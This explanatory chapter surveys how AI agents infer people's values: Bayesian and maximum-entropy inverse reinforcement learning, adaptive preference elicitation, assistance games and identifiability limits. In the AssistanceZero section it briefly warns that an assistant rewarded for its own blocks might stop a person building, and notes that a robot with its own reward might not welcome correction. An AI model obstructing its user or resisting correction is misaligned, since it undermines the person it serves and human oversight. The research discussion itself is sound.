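Many choices make sense only as part of a plan. Suppose Nora pays $80 for a night at an airport hotel, the only place from which she can catch an early flight that gets her home three hours sooner. If she values an hour at $20, the plan leaves her $20 worse off (3 × 20 − 80), and if she values it at $60, the plan leaves her $100 better off. With the same β, the chance that she books the hotel is 0.40 in the first case and 0.88 in the second. The booking is therefore evidence of how much she values her time, but only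 if the agent knows about the flight. Otherwise, the agent could conclude that she likes airport hotels.

*Inverse reinforcement learning* does this for sequences of any length by inferring a reward, which is utility collected step by step, from a person's actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and looks for the actions that collect the most of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the inverse problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998) as finding the reward function that someone is optimising, given measurements of their behaviour in various circumstances, measurements of their sensory inputs, and a model of their surroundings. All three matter for Nora. For example, an agent that didn't know she believed Zoe lived an hour away would misjudge how much she wanted to see Zoe.

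*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that even slight changes in the surroundings can make a copied pattern of behaviour useless, while the reward function still applies. If the airline moves the early flight to the afternoon, an agent that has only copied Nora's bookings will keep paying for the hotel, whereas one that has estimated what an hour is worth to her can work out that she no longer needs it. Copying is simpler, though, and may be enough for a fixed routine.

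*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Russell, described all the reward functions under which a given pattern of behaviour would be optimal, and gave three algorithms for finding one. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the algorithms need a further criterion for choosing among them. For example, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

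Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept a probability for every reward function instead of choosing one. Their choice model is the logistic formula extended to plans:

P(a | s, R) = exp(α × Q(s, a, R)) / Z

Here s is the situation, a is the action and R is a candidate reward function. Q(s, a, R) is the total reward the person can expect from taking that action now and acting as well as possible afterwards, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The number α has the same role as β, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all the available actions, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the hotel, Q includes the three hours Nora will save the next morning.

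The method assumes that the person is trying to collect reward rather than experimenting, and that they would act the same way whenever the same situation came up. The agent can then multiply the probabilities of all the observed actions, as it did with the three bookings. The prior can include knowledge about the task, for example that most situations matter very little and a few matter a lot. Ramachandran and Amir proved that Ng and Russell's algorithm amounts to picking the most probable reward function under one prior of this kind. They also proved that an agent unsure of the reward function does best, on average, by acting on the mean of its estimates, which is how Nora's agent decided about the $90 flight.

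Tests of the Bayesian method used simulated learners in random environments of 10 to 1,000 situations. Some learners had not reached the best behaviour, and others planned slightly less far ahead than the task lasted. The Bayesian method recovered their rewards more accurately than Ng and Russell's method, and acting on its estimates lost less reward.

Applying the formula separately at each fork can distort the estimate of a driver's preferences. For example, three equally good routes might connect two towns. One leaves by the north road, and the other two share the south road before they split. A step-by-step model gives each road out of town a probability of one half, so the northern route gets 50 per cent and each southern route gets 25. A driver's northern trips would then count as weaker evidence of a preference than southern ones, only because of where the roads fork.

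In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues applied the exponential formula to whole routes instead, so that routes with equal reward get equal probability. The maximum entropy principle is to match the features of the routes people took, such as miles of motorway or the number of hard left turns, while assuming as little else as possible. They used GPS records of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles, and a map of over 300,000 road segments. The program learned from a fifth of the usable trips, then predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403 from their start and end points.

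Its most likely route shared 79 per cent of its distance with the driver's actual route, against 77 per cent for the step-by-step model and 72 per cent for a program that assumed drivers took the fastest route. It matched at least nine-tenths of the route on 53 per cent of trips, compared with 43 per cent for the fastest-route program. The learned costs therefore improved the predictions, though the crude assumption that drivers want the fastest route already matched most of the distance. The model also used the same costs for all 25 drivers. Ziebart and colleagues suggested that the same method could personalise routes by passively observing one user, but the test doesn't show how many trips that would take.

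### Choosing what to ask

An agent that only watches its user has to wait for an informative choice. It could instead ask a question, using the same probabilities to help decide which one. Asking about whatever the candidate values differ on most can waste the question.

Before Nora's first booking, the agent thinks an hour of her time is equally likely to be worth $20 or $60 to her. It is choosing between a slow flight and one that costs $90 more and saves two hours. Without asking, it takes the slow flight. If it asks what an hour is worth and she says $20, nothing changes. If she says $60, it switches to the fast flight and she gains 2 × 60 − 90 = $30. The question is therefore worth 0.5 × $30 = $15 on average. This expected improvement in the decision is called the *value of information*. If the fast flight cost only $30 more, the agent would be just as uncertain about the value of her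 time, but the fast flight would be better at either value, so her answer couldn't change the decision and the question would be worth nothing.

Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) built an interview around this quantity in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*. The interview was about prenatal testing, where a woman can have one of two tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raise the risk of miscarriage, and the more accurate one, which is also available earlier, raises it more. The right choice depends heavily on how she feels about each outcome. Doctors had often avoided this problem by using a single utility function for everybody, which led to the recommendation that all women over 35 be tested.

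The usual way to measure utilities is tiring. The interviewer names an outcome and asks whether the woman would prefer it for certain or a gamble with, say, a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. If she prefers the certain outcome, its utility to her is above 0.7, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1. The interviewer varies the odds until she is indifferent between the two, then starts again with the next outcome, and the model of prenatal testing had 108 outcomes. The procedure also leads people towards the point of indifference, where they make the most mistakes.

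The adaptive interview starts with a prior drawn from other people's utilities. The program finds the best strategy given its current estimate of the woman's utilities, then estimates how much she would lose, on average, if it recommended that strategy without asking anything more. If the loss is below a set threshold, it stops. Otherwise it asks the gamble question with the highest value of information, updates its estimate of her utilities and repeats these steps. The next question is often about a different outcome, since measuring the utility of the first one exactly may not help.

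Chajewska and colleagues tested this on utility functions collected from 51 pregnant women in an earlier study, using four-fifths of them to form the prior and the rest to supply answers to the program's questions. With the looser of two thresholds, the program needed an average of 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was between 0.01 and 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9 questions and cut the loss to 0.015 or less. Most of the questions were well away from the woman's point of indifference, so they should have been fairly easy to answer.

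Some cases were much worse than average. Under the looser threshold, one interview ran to 16 questions, and one recommendation lost 0.28, more than a quarter of the distance between the best outcome and the worst. Short interviews rely on the prior, so they suit people whose utilities resemble those of the women in the database. Answers from stored utility functions are consistent, but Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that many people's answers are not. The program looks only one question ahead, because evaluating every possible series of questions would take too long, so it can miss two questions that would help only in combination.

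Later work dropped the prior. Wang and Boutilier chose questions to reduce *minimax regret*, the smallest worst-case loss that any recommendation can guarantee. For the $90 flight, booking the fast option loses at most $50 (if an hour is worth $20 to Nora), and booking the slow one loses at most $30 (if an hour is worth $60). The slow flight is the safer recommendation, however likely either value is. This method suits an agent with no trustworthy data about similar people, though it can lead the agent to guard against values that hardly anyone holds.

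### The assistance game

In all of these methods, the agent draws conclusions from data the person provides, such as the flights Nora books and the answers she gives to questions. But a person who knows that an agent is learning from them has a reason to behave differently. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treated the person and the agent as players in one game, now usually called an *assistance game*.

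"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" identifies two faults in the simple plan of inferring a person's reward function and giving it to a robot. First, a robot that learned from someone's morning coffee routine would want coffee for itself, when it should want the person to have coffee. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes people act as they would if nobody were watching, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher would slow down and show where the spare beans are.

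In the game, the person and the robot act in a shared world and receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_R; θ). Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action and θ (theta) stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot has only a prior over θ, which both players know, and sees what the person does. The reward includes no bonus for teaching, learning or asking a question, so each of these happens only when it raises the shared reward.

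Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an example in which a woman and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the woman and a staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. She goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 to her, rather than one of each, worth 1. But a robot that sees her make two staples will conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a good margin, and make 90 more, worth 90 × 0.51 = 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses her 0.02 on her own turn but gains her 4.1 on the robot's.

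The same arithmetic shows when she should teach this way. One of each, followed by 50 of each, is worth 51 whatever θ is. Two staples followed by 90 staples are worth 92 × (1 − θ). She does better with one of each when 51 is greater than 92 × (1 − θ), that is, when θ is above 41/92, or about 0.45. By symmetry, the upper limit is 51/92, or about 0.55. Someone working alone would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A robot that assumed she was working alone would therefore conclude that θ was exactly 0.5, when it could infer only that θ was between about 0.45 and 0.55.

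The shared reward also gives the robot a reason to ask questions. Suppose it must act before she has made anything, and every value of θ is equally likely. Its best choice is to make 50 of each, which is worth 50. If it could first ask whether she mainly wants paperclips, mainly wants staples or wants a mixture, it could make the right batch each time. The average reward would rise to about 67.8, a gain of nearly 18 for both of them. A robot with its own reward for finishing quickly would not have the same reason to ask, or to welcome a correction.

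In a larger simulation, a robot had to learn which parts of a grid were valuable from a demonstration. A demonstrator who simply maximised reward went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. A demonstrator who took the robot's learning into account visited the other good areas too. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot did better after the second kind of demonstration. It also learned best when it assumed the demonstrator was fairly good but imperfect. When it assumed a perfect demonstrator, too many reward functions predicted the same route for it to tell them apart. It could learn nothing from the route if it assumed the demonstrator moved at random.

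These results assume that the two players can agree beforehand on how to interpret each other's actions, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call clearly infeasible in reality. Real users would have to guess how their agent learns. In the game in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the person takes the robot's current beliefs into account when choosing actions. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for both sides to learn good strategies over repeated encounters.

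For years the game was too hard to solve beyond toy problems. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied it to building houses in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10^400 possible goals where earlier studies had fewer than 20. Only the person could see the blueprint. The person and the assistant each gained a point for every correct block and lost a point for every wrong one.

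A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the assistant's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Rewarding it only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that an assistant trained that way might stop the person from building in order to place the blocks itself. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next, and a separate search program uses those predictions to plan. This is the flight calculation on a much larger scale, with a network's estimate in place of an exact posterior.

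The assistant significantly reduced the number of blocks that real players had to place or break. Players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. It also learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block off the top, it removed the other extra blocks.

The assistant had trained with a simulated person. Simulated players that only maximised reward predicted real people's actions badly. After three minutes, one of them had finished 79 per cent of a house, while real players had finished 25 per cent. Laidlaw and colleagues got the best assistants from a simulation that combined planning with imitation of recorded players.

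### What language models do with the calculation

Most agents built on language models don't use formulas. ChatGPT's prose profile, for instance, has no weights or probabilities for the user's values, so the model has to work out what the profile implies for a particular request. This approach can work well, as it did for Claude in Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment. A language model can also use evidence that is hard to put into a formula, such as an email in which Nora says she hates missing her son's bedtime.

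Combining evidence over several choices is harder for language models. In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models recommend flights to simulated users over five rounds. Each round offered three flights that differed in departure time, duration, stops and price. The model recommended one, then learned which the user preferred. Each of the 624 possible users had a strong or weak preference for high or low values of each feature, or no preference. This is few enough users for a program to apply Bayes' rule exactly, and Qiu and colleagues built one as a benchmark.

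After one round the exact program picked the user's favourite from new sets of flights 58 per cent of the time, and after five rounds 81 per cent. Eight language models, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, scored between 37 and 58 per cent after five rounds, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. Most had hardly improved since the first round. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much, and neither did extending the task to 30 rounds. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, untrained models often use rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest flight. People who played the assistant did about as poorly as the models, at 47 per cent. All eight models are now well behind the best available, so the scores are weak evidence of how a current model would do.

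Qiu and colleagues then trained copies of three small models on either the user's actual choices or the exact program's recommendations, which were often wrong in the early rounds. Models trained on the program's recommendations reached 68 to 76 per cent after five rounds, compared with 53 to 62 per cent for those trained on the user's choices. This is probably because nobody could deduce the user's choice from one or two bookings, so training on it rewards a model for settling on an answer too early, whereas the program's recommendation is the best guess that the evidence supports. The skill also carried over to recommending hotels and to shopping among real products, where writing out the exact calculation would be difficult.

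Another option is to keep the calculation and use a language model to supply its parts. In *Value of Information* (2026), a model reads a user's past flight choices and estimates a probability for each possible preference about each flight feature. It also writes a multiple-choice question about one aspect of the user's preferences that would help decide between the available flights. This resembles the adaptive interview for prenatal testing, but the probabilities come from the model's reading of the user's history rather than from a database of other people's utilities. Anyone checking the agent can see these probabilities, but they may not match the ones Bayes' rule would give.

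A trained model's estimates of its user's values can't be read directly. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, looked for them inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They fitted simple statistical readouts, called probes, to the models' internal activity to test whether it contained the exact program's estimates. In Gemma 2 9B, the main model they studied, the estimates became readable in the middle layers, more clearly after training on the program's guesses than after training on correct answers. Swapping the estimates between these two versions showed that they affected the recommendations. The version trained on correct answers made better recommendations when it received the other version's estimates, but still not as good as the other version's.

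That version also held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. A more accurate readout of the beliefs was not associated with choices closer to the exact program's in either version. A developer who read such a model's estimate of what Nora wants could not rely on it to predict which flight the model would book for her.

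## Why the same choices can fit different values

After Nora had booked the fast flight three times, her agent assigned a probability of 0.95 to an hour being worth $60 to her rather than $20. But suppose these were work trips and her employer paid the extra $100. Anyone who likes getting home early takes the faster flight when someone else is paying, so the bookings are almost no evidence of what Nora would spend herself. An agent that doesn't know about the employer keeps applying the same formula, and after ten fast bookings it puts the probability of $60 above 0.9999. If an hour is worth $20 to her, the agent will waste her money on fast flights when she pays for flights herself.

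The extra data made the agent more confident but no more accurate, because its choice model misrepresented the options Nora was choosing between. Researchers call the use of a wrong choice model *misspecification*. It can cause a *misreading*, a difference between the values the agent acts on and the values the person holds.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) deals with mistakes about which options a person had. In one example, a shopper buys the product in flashy packaging because they had no real chance to judge the cheaper one on its merits. A robot that misses this wrongly infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the shopper's choice is, by their true values, the worst of the options the robot thinks they had, so the robot's estimate moves strongly towards the opposite values.

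Nora's agent could avoid its mistake by checking whose card paid for the flights. A harder problem is that even if the agent knew every fact about her circumstances and behaviour, it still couldn't determine her values. Values are *identifiable* from a kind of data if enough of that data could single them out, and they aren't identifiable from behaviour alone.

### Two unknowns behind every choice

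*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) starts with an agent that knows more than any real agent could. It knows how the world works and what the person would do in every possible situation, which is her *policy*, π. It would therefore learn nothing new from observing her further.

The agent has to split this policy into a reward function and a *planner*. The reward function, R, describes what the person wants. The planner, p, is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the evidence if p(R) = π.

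Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function fits a person's behaviour. To prove this, they pair any reward function R with a planner that ignores R and always produces that behaviour, π. Even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore rules out no values unless the agent also assumes something about how the person plans. Using an earlier result about corrupted rewards, they added that an agent without such an assumption has no safe option. Whatever it does on the person's behalf, she might hold values under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

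For a small example, suppose Nora has spent every free evening since March at her desk instead of seeing friends. All of these pairs predict exactly that:

| What an evening is worth to Nora | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Desk 10, friends 6 | She takes the option worth more |
| Desk 6, friends 10 | She gives in to the pull of unfinished work |
| Desk −10, friends −6 | She always takes the option worth less |
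| Desk 1, friends 0, because the desk is what she picks | She takes the option worth more |
| Desk 0, friends 0 | She follows a fixed list of what to do each evening |

In the row with minus signs, Nora wants the opposite of what she wants in the top row, and she makes the wrong choice every time. If an agent believed the top row, it would turn down Zoe's dinner, but if it believed the row with minus signs, it would accept.

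Watching Nora in new situations can't rule out the absurd pairs, because they can match any behaviour. Let −p be the planner that does with each reward function what p would do with its negative. Then applying −p to −R gives p(−(−R)), which is p(R). If the pair (p, R) predicts that Nora will cancel her plans next week to visit a sick friend, the reversed pair (−p, −R) predicts that too.

### Why the simplest explanation is no better

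Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann tested whether this preference, known as Occam's razor, would pick out the true pair. They measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. The argument has four steps:

1. Anyone who has a pair that fits can compute the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes very little extra code. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
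2. The fixed list is the policy plus a reward of zero. The pair that rewards Nora for whatever she does is the policy plus an instruction to take the highest reward. Each adds only a few lines, so both are about as simple as a pair can be.
3. Reversing a pair adds little more than two minus signs, so a person's true values and their exact opposite are about equally simple.
4. The true pair is probably a good deal more complex than the absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity counts against it.

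The first three steps are proofs, given a suitable programming language. The fourth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann supported with evidence about people. A realistic planner has to specify how strongly each bias acts, and that can vary from case to case. In one experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. The planner also has to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people disagree about that. When psychologists asked what was rational in the Allais choices, where many people give certainty extra value, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. A full description of Nora's behaviour doesn't settle these questions, so the true pair has to include extra information that does.

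### What ordinary assumptions can settle

The logistic choice model excludes the reversed pair because it assumes that people take better options more often than worse ones. The theorem shows that the designer has to supply this assumption, since no behaviour could confirm it. It doesn't show that nobody can learn another person's values, or that a real agent is likely to decide that Nora hates everything she chooses. The results about simplicity also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has the shortest description, and Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages as unreasonable without precisely defining a reasonable one.

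People work out what others want every day, and they often agree about it. An obvious reply to the theorem is that ordinary assumptions are enough to infer values, for example that people mostly pursue what they want and usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann accept much of this. They infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a few of them would let an agent learn the rest from data.

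Ordinary assumptions rule out the last three rows of Nora's table. They don't rule out either of the first two, in which she either loves her work or neglects her friends against her better judgement, because both kinds of people are common.

Armstrong and Mindermann give a poker example in which the same action has two ordinary but opposite explanations. Alice has a strong hand, Bob has been betting confidently, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the odds, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. An agent could tell which explanation is right by watching her play when she knows Bob's cards, but only if it assumes that she wants the same thing in both games.

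Asking Nora has a similar limit, because her answer is also behaviour, and a person who always erred would give the wrong answer. But if we assume she usually means what she says, a remark that she misses her friends is good evidence for the second row. A language model is trained on a great deal of human writing and probably starts with many such assumptions, including some that people disagree about.

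### Which mistakes in the choice model matter

An agent that rules out absurd planners still has a choice model that is only roughly right. How much this matters depends on the kind of error. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) identifies which errors the standard models tolerate.

Some ambiguity is harmless. If the logistic model is correct and the agent has unlimited data, many reward functions still fit, but they all rank the available plans in the same order, so the agent could use any of them and choose equally well. This no longer holds when actions have different consequences from those in the agent's data, or when later rewards are weighted differently.

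The airport hotel shows how this happens. Suppose a reward tomorrow counts for 0.9 of the same reward today, an extreme discount that keeps the arithmetic short. On one account of Nora's values, a night at the hotel costs her 80 and getting home early the next day is worth 180. On another, the night costs her 980 and getting home early is worth 1,180. The plan has the same value on both accounts:

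- −80 + 0.9 × 180 = 82
- −980 + 0.9 × 1,180 = 82

So Nora would behave the same way whichever account was true. But if a reward tomorrow counts for 0.8 instead, the plan is worth 64 on the first account and −36 on the second, so booking the hotel is worthwhile only on the first. A smaller change in the discount can have the same effect if the amounts are larger.

Mistakes about the effects of actions can be just as serious. Skalse and Abate describe a slippery floor on which a step to the right is equally likely to land straight to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing straight to the right and 0 for landing on either diagonal, while another gives −1 for straight and 2 for either diagonal. Both give an average of 1 for stepping right. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, stepping right earns 3 under the first function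 and −1 under the second.

An agent can also misread its user's values if it is wrong about how much the user discounts the future or about what the user's actions lead to. Skalse and Abate measured error on a scale from 0, when two reward functions rank plans identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They proved that however small the agent's mistake about the discount or the consequences, the error is not guaranteed to be below 0.5.

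This is a worst case, and some of the reward functions behind it are implausible. Few people would think that a night in a hotel is as bad for Nora as losing $980 and that getting home three hours early makes up for it. An agent that considers only plausible values may therefore be safer, provided the person's true values are among them. Skalse and Abate note that their proof about discounting no longer applies if, for instance, the agent considers only reward functions that reward a single step.

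Misjudging how noisy someone's choices are matters much less. In the logistic model, behaviour depends on utility multiplied by β, which measures how reliably the person picks the better option. An agent that assumes half the true β therefore infers utilities twice as large, which rank every plan in the same order. Any other mistake about how the person chooses makes part of the ranking wrong, and if the agent assumes a perfect chooser, every mistake does.

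This result assumes that the agent can rescale everything, including the worth of a dollar, but the earlier flight calculation fixed a dollar at one unit of utility. If an hour is worth $60 to Nora and her true β is 0.01, but the agent assumes 0.02, its estimate will settle at about $47 however many of these bookings it sees. It would then turn down a flight that costs $50 per hour saved, even though she would want it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats a wrong noise level as rescaling, and finds that the loss grows with the square of the mismatch, so halving the mismatch cuts the loss to about a quarter.

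Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also proved a negative result for actions that vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observations, they could construct a person whose behaviour differed from the agent's model by an arbitrarily small amount but whose values were still far from the agent's estimate. However, this person departs from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which would be a remarkable coincidence in a real person.

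Hong and colleagues' positive result assumes log-concavity. Roughly, this means that someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla never switches to vanilla as the reward for chocolate rises. Under this assumption, the average squared error in the estimated values is at most a constant multiple of the average gap between real and assumed behaviour, so a more accurate model of people lowers the limit on the error. Many natural biases seem to meet the condition, though the researchers found a simple navigation problem that doesn't.

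Hong and colleagues tested the idea with simulated biases and with data from 10 people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. When the agent assumed they were nearly perfect pilots, it misjudged where they were trying to land. Its estimate improved as the researchers moved its model of the players closer to their pooled behaviour, and they saw no sign of a small error in the model causing a large error in the estimate.

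Hong and colleagues also found that a slightly wrong discount caused only small errors, while Skalse and Abate proved that it can cause very large ones. Both results can hold because they rest on different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data would single out one set of values, and in their experiments the agent had to learn only one number, such as the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allowed any reward function. They also criticised Hong and colleagues for measuring error by the distance between reward functions, because two functions can be close and still lead to very different behaviour. An agent that already knows Nora is trading time against money, and needs only the rate, has a problem like the landing game, while one that has to discover what she cares about is closer to Skalse and Abate's worst case.

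The agent's assumptions about how a person is biased also matter. In *Human irrationality* (2021), irrational behaviour sometimes made it easier for a robot to infer what a person wanted, provided the robot knew what kind of irrationality to expect. Wrongly assuming logistic choice did much more harm than the irrationality itself. For example, someone who plans only four steps ahead may walk to a nearby reward because they can't see a much better one further off. A robot using the logistic model would conclude that the distant reward can't be much better.

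An agent might try to learn a person's biases as well as their values, but it would again have to infer two unknowns from the same choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users with a confirmation bias, who learn more from good results than from bad ones. A passive observer can't distinguish such a user from an unbiased user in a setting where the rewards have a different scale. The proposed remedy is to change the rewards and see how the user responds. This may work, but many people would object to a personal assistant that experimented on them.

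### False beliefs

Nora mistakenly believes that Zoe lives an hour away, which can make Nora seem less keen to see Zoe than she is. The agent therefore has to estimate Nora's values and beliefs together.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers a character's preferences from their route through a small town with two branches of a donut shop, a vegetarian café and a noodle shop. In one scene, the character takes a long route and ends up at the café. They may be avoiding the donut shop, or they may have set out for the noodle shop without knowing that it was closed. The program keeps both explanations, and infers a strong liking for noodles only if the character expected the noodle shop to be open.

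When Evans and colleagues showed the same scene to 40 people and asked for explanations, the top three matched the program's. But the researchers had given the program only a few kinds of belief and bias to check. In daily life, a user's false belief could be about almost anything, and it may not be among the possibilities the agent checks.

False beliefs are still easier to deal with than most causes of misreading, because the agent can often correct them. It can tell Nora that Zoe has moved and see what Nora does.

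Beliefs also change with experience. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who at first acts poorly in an unfamiliar setting and gradually improves. It proves guarantees for methods of inferring the person's values under some models of how the person learns, and proves that no guarantee is possible under others. A user's choices in their first month with a new airline or in a new city are probably weaker evidence of their values than their choices in the tenth.

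### Choices people regret

Someone may know all the facts and still do what they wish they wouldn't. Evans and colleagues give the example of a person who smokes every day, wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. A model could predict this person's smoking very well and still be wrong about what they value.

The program represents temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the discount. Suppose k is 1 and d is in days. A person choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, they compare 100/31 = 3.23 with 110/32 = 3.44 and choose the $110. On day 30, they change their mind and take the $100.

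In the town, a character who doesn't foresee this change of mind sets off for the vegetarian café, comes to a donut shop on the way and goes in. One who does foresee it takes a longer route to avoid the shop. Evans and colleagues then gave their model three trips, two ending at the donut shop and one at the café. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the character preferred the café, because the long detour on that trip looked like an effort to avoid temptation. A standard model would infer a preference for donuts and treat the café trip as noise.

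Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54 per cent also thought the character preferred the café. Evans and colleagues take this as support for the model, but nearly half of the people reached the opposite conclusion from the same evidence and presumably much the same everyday assumptions. Agreement with human judges also does not prove that an inference is correct, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs other standards.

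Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examined the same problem on social media. They compare a platform to a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and kindly refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a thoughtful self. After each item, such as a post or video, the thoughtful self still wants more with probability q. The impulsive self moves on to the next item with probability p, whatever the thoughtful self wants. On average:

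number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item while the user still wants more, and W is what they could have gained by spending the time on something else. The first term in each line covers the part of the session the user wanted, and the second covers the part when they couldn't stop.

Let v = 2 and W = 1. If q is 0.9 and p is 0, the user sees 10 items on average, wants all of them and gains 10. If q is 5/6 and p is 0.8, the user again sees 10 items on average, but wants only 6 of them and gains 6 − 4 = 2. A platform that measured only session length would rate both users as equally well served.

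The platform might then make matters worse by trying to lengthen sessions. If it keeps q at 5/6 and raises p until the average session reaches 12 items, the user gains nothing. Any further increase makes the user quit the platform, so an outside observer sees use rise steadily and then suddenly stop.

Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy, so the harm comes entirely from a wrong model of the user. They point out that a browser plug-in that reordered a person's feed for them would have the same problem if it learned only from clicks. So would a personal delegate that chose what Nora watches in the evening. The delegate can't solve the problem by treating every impulse as a mistake, because people are sometimes glad to have seen things they couldn't stop watching. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that even a small amount of data about the content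 other than clicks could help.

Their model also treats the thoughtful self's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described, though many people would agree with it. It may be wrong for someone who regrets every evening off because they are too hard on themselves.

### Values that no single ranking captures

All of these methods assume that Nora has a utility function to find. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues dispute this in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They call the standard approach *preferentist*. It assumes that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, and that an AI system serves a person well when it satisfies those preferences as far as possible.

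One of their objections is that people's values can be *incommensurable*, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. Nora may have no rate at which she would exchange an old friendship for a grant. She may be undecided between dinner with Zoe and an evening on the application, and may well stay undecided even if the dinner were slightly better. If she were merely indifferent, that improvement would lead her to choose dinner. A utility function can't represent this difference, because it assigns each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

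Another objection is that people construct their preferences from reasons and from concepts such as loyalty or good work, often at the moment they have to choose. An agent that records only that Nora chose her desk misses her reason, which might be that a colleague's job depended on the grant. The agent then can't tell what she would do once the colleague has found another job.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences exist in layers, from passing wants to long-term commitments, and that it is unclear which layer should have authority. Even an agent that has inferred every layer correctly faces this problem.

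There is still a good case for preference models. Mathematicians and economists have proved that anyone whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions behaves as if maximising a utility function, so the agent needn't assume that Nora actually assigns numbers to her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that the approach has been "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics. They also say in the logistic formula's favour that it can be justified as a model of people for whom thinking takes effort and can be extended to ordinary speech. In the lottery experiment, a simple economic model predicted people's new choices about as well as a language model did.

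A defender can also say that the agent has to do something. Nora will spend Thursday evening either at Zoe's or at her desk, and any rule for deciding such cases gives some relative weight to friendship and work. It may be better to state that weight so that she can see it and object.

The mathematical results don't settle the dispute, because they usually assume that a person can rank any two options, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt. The argument from necessity is stronger, but it shows only that the agent needs a rule for acting, not that the rule describes something Nora already wanted.

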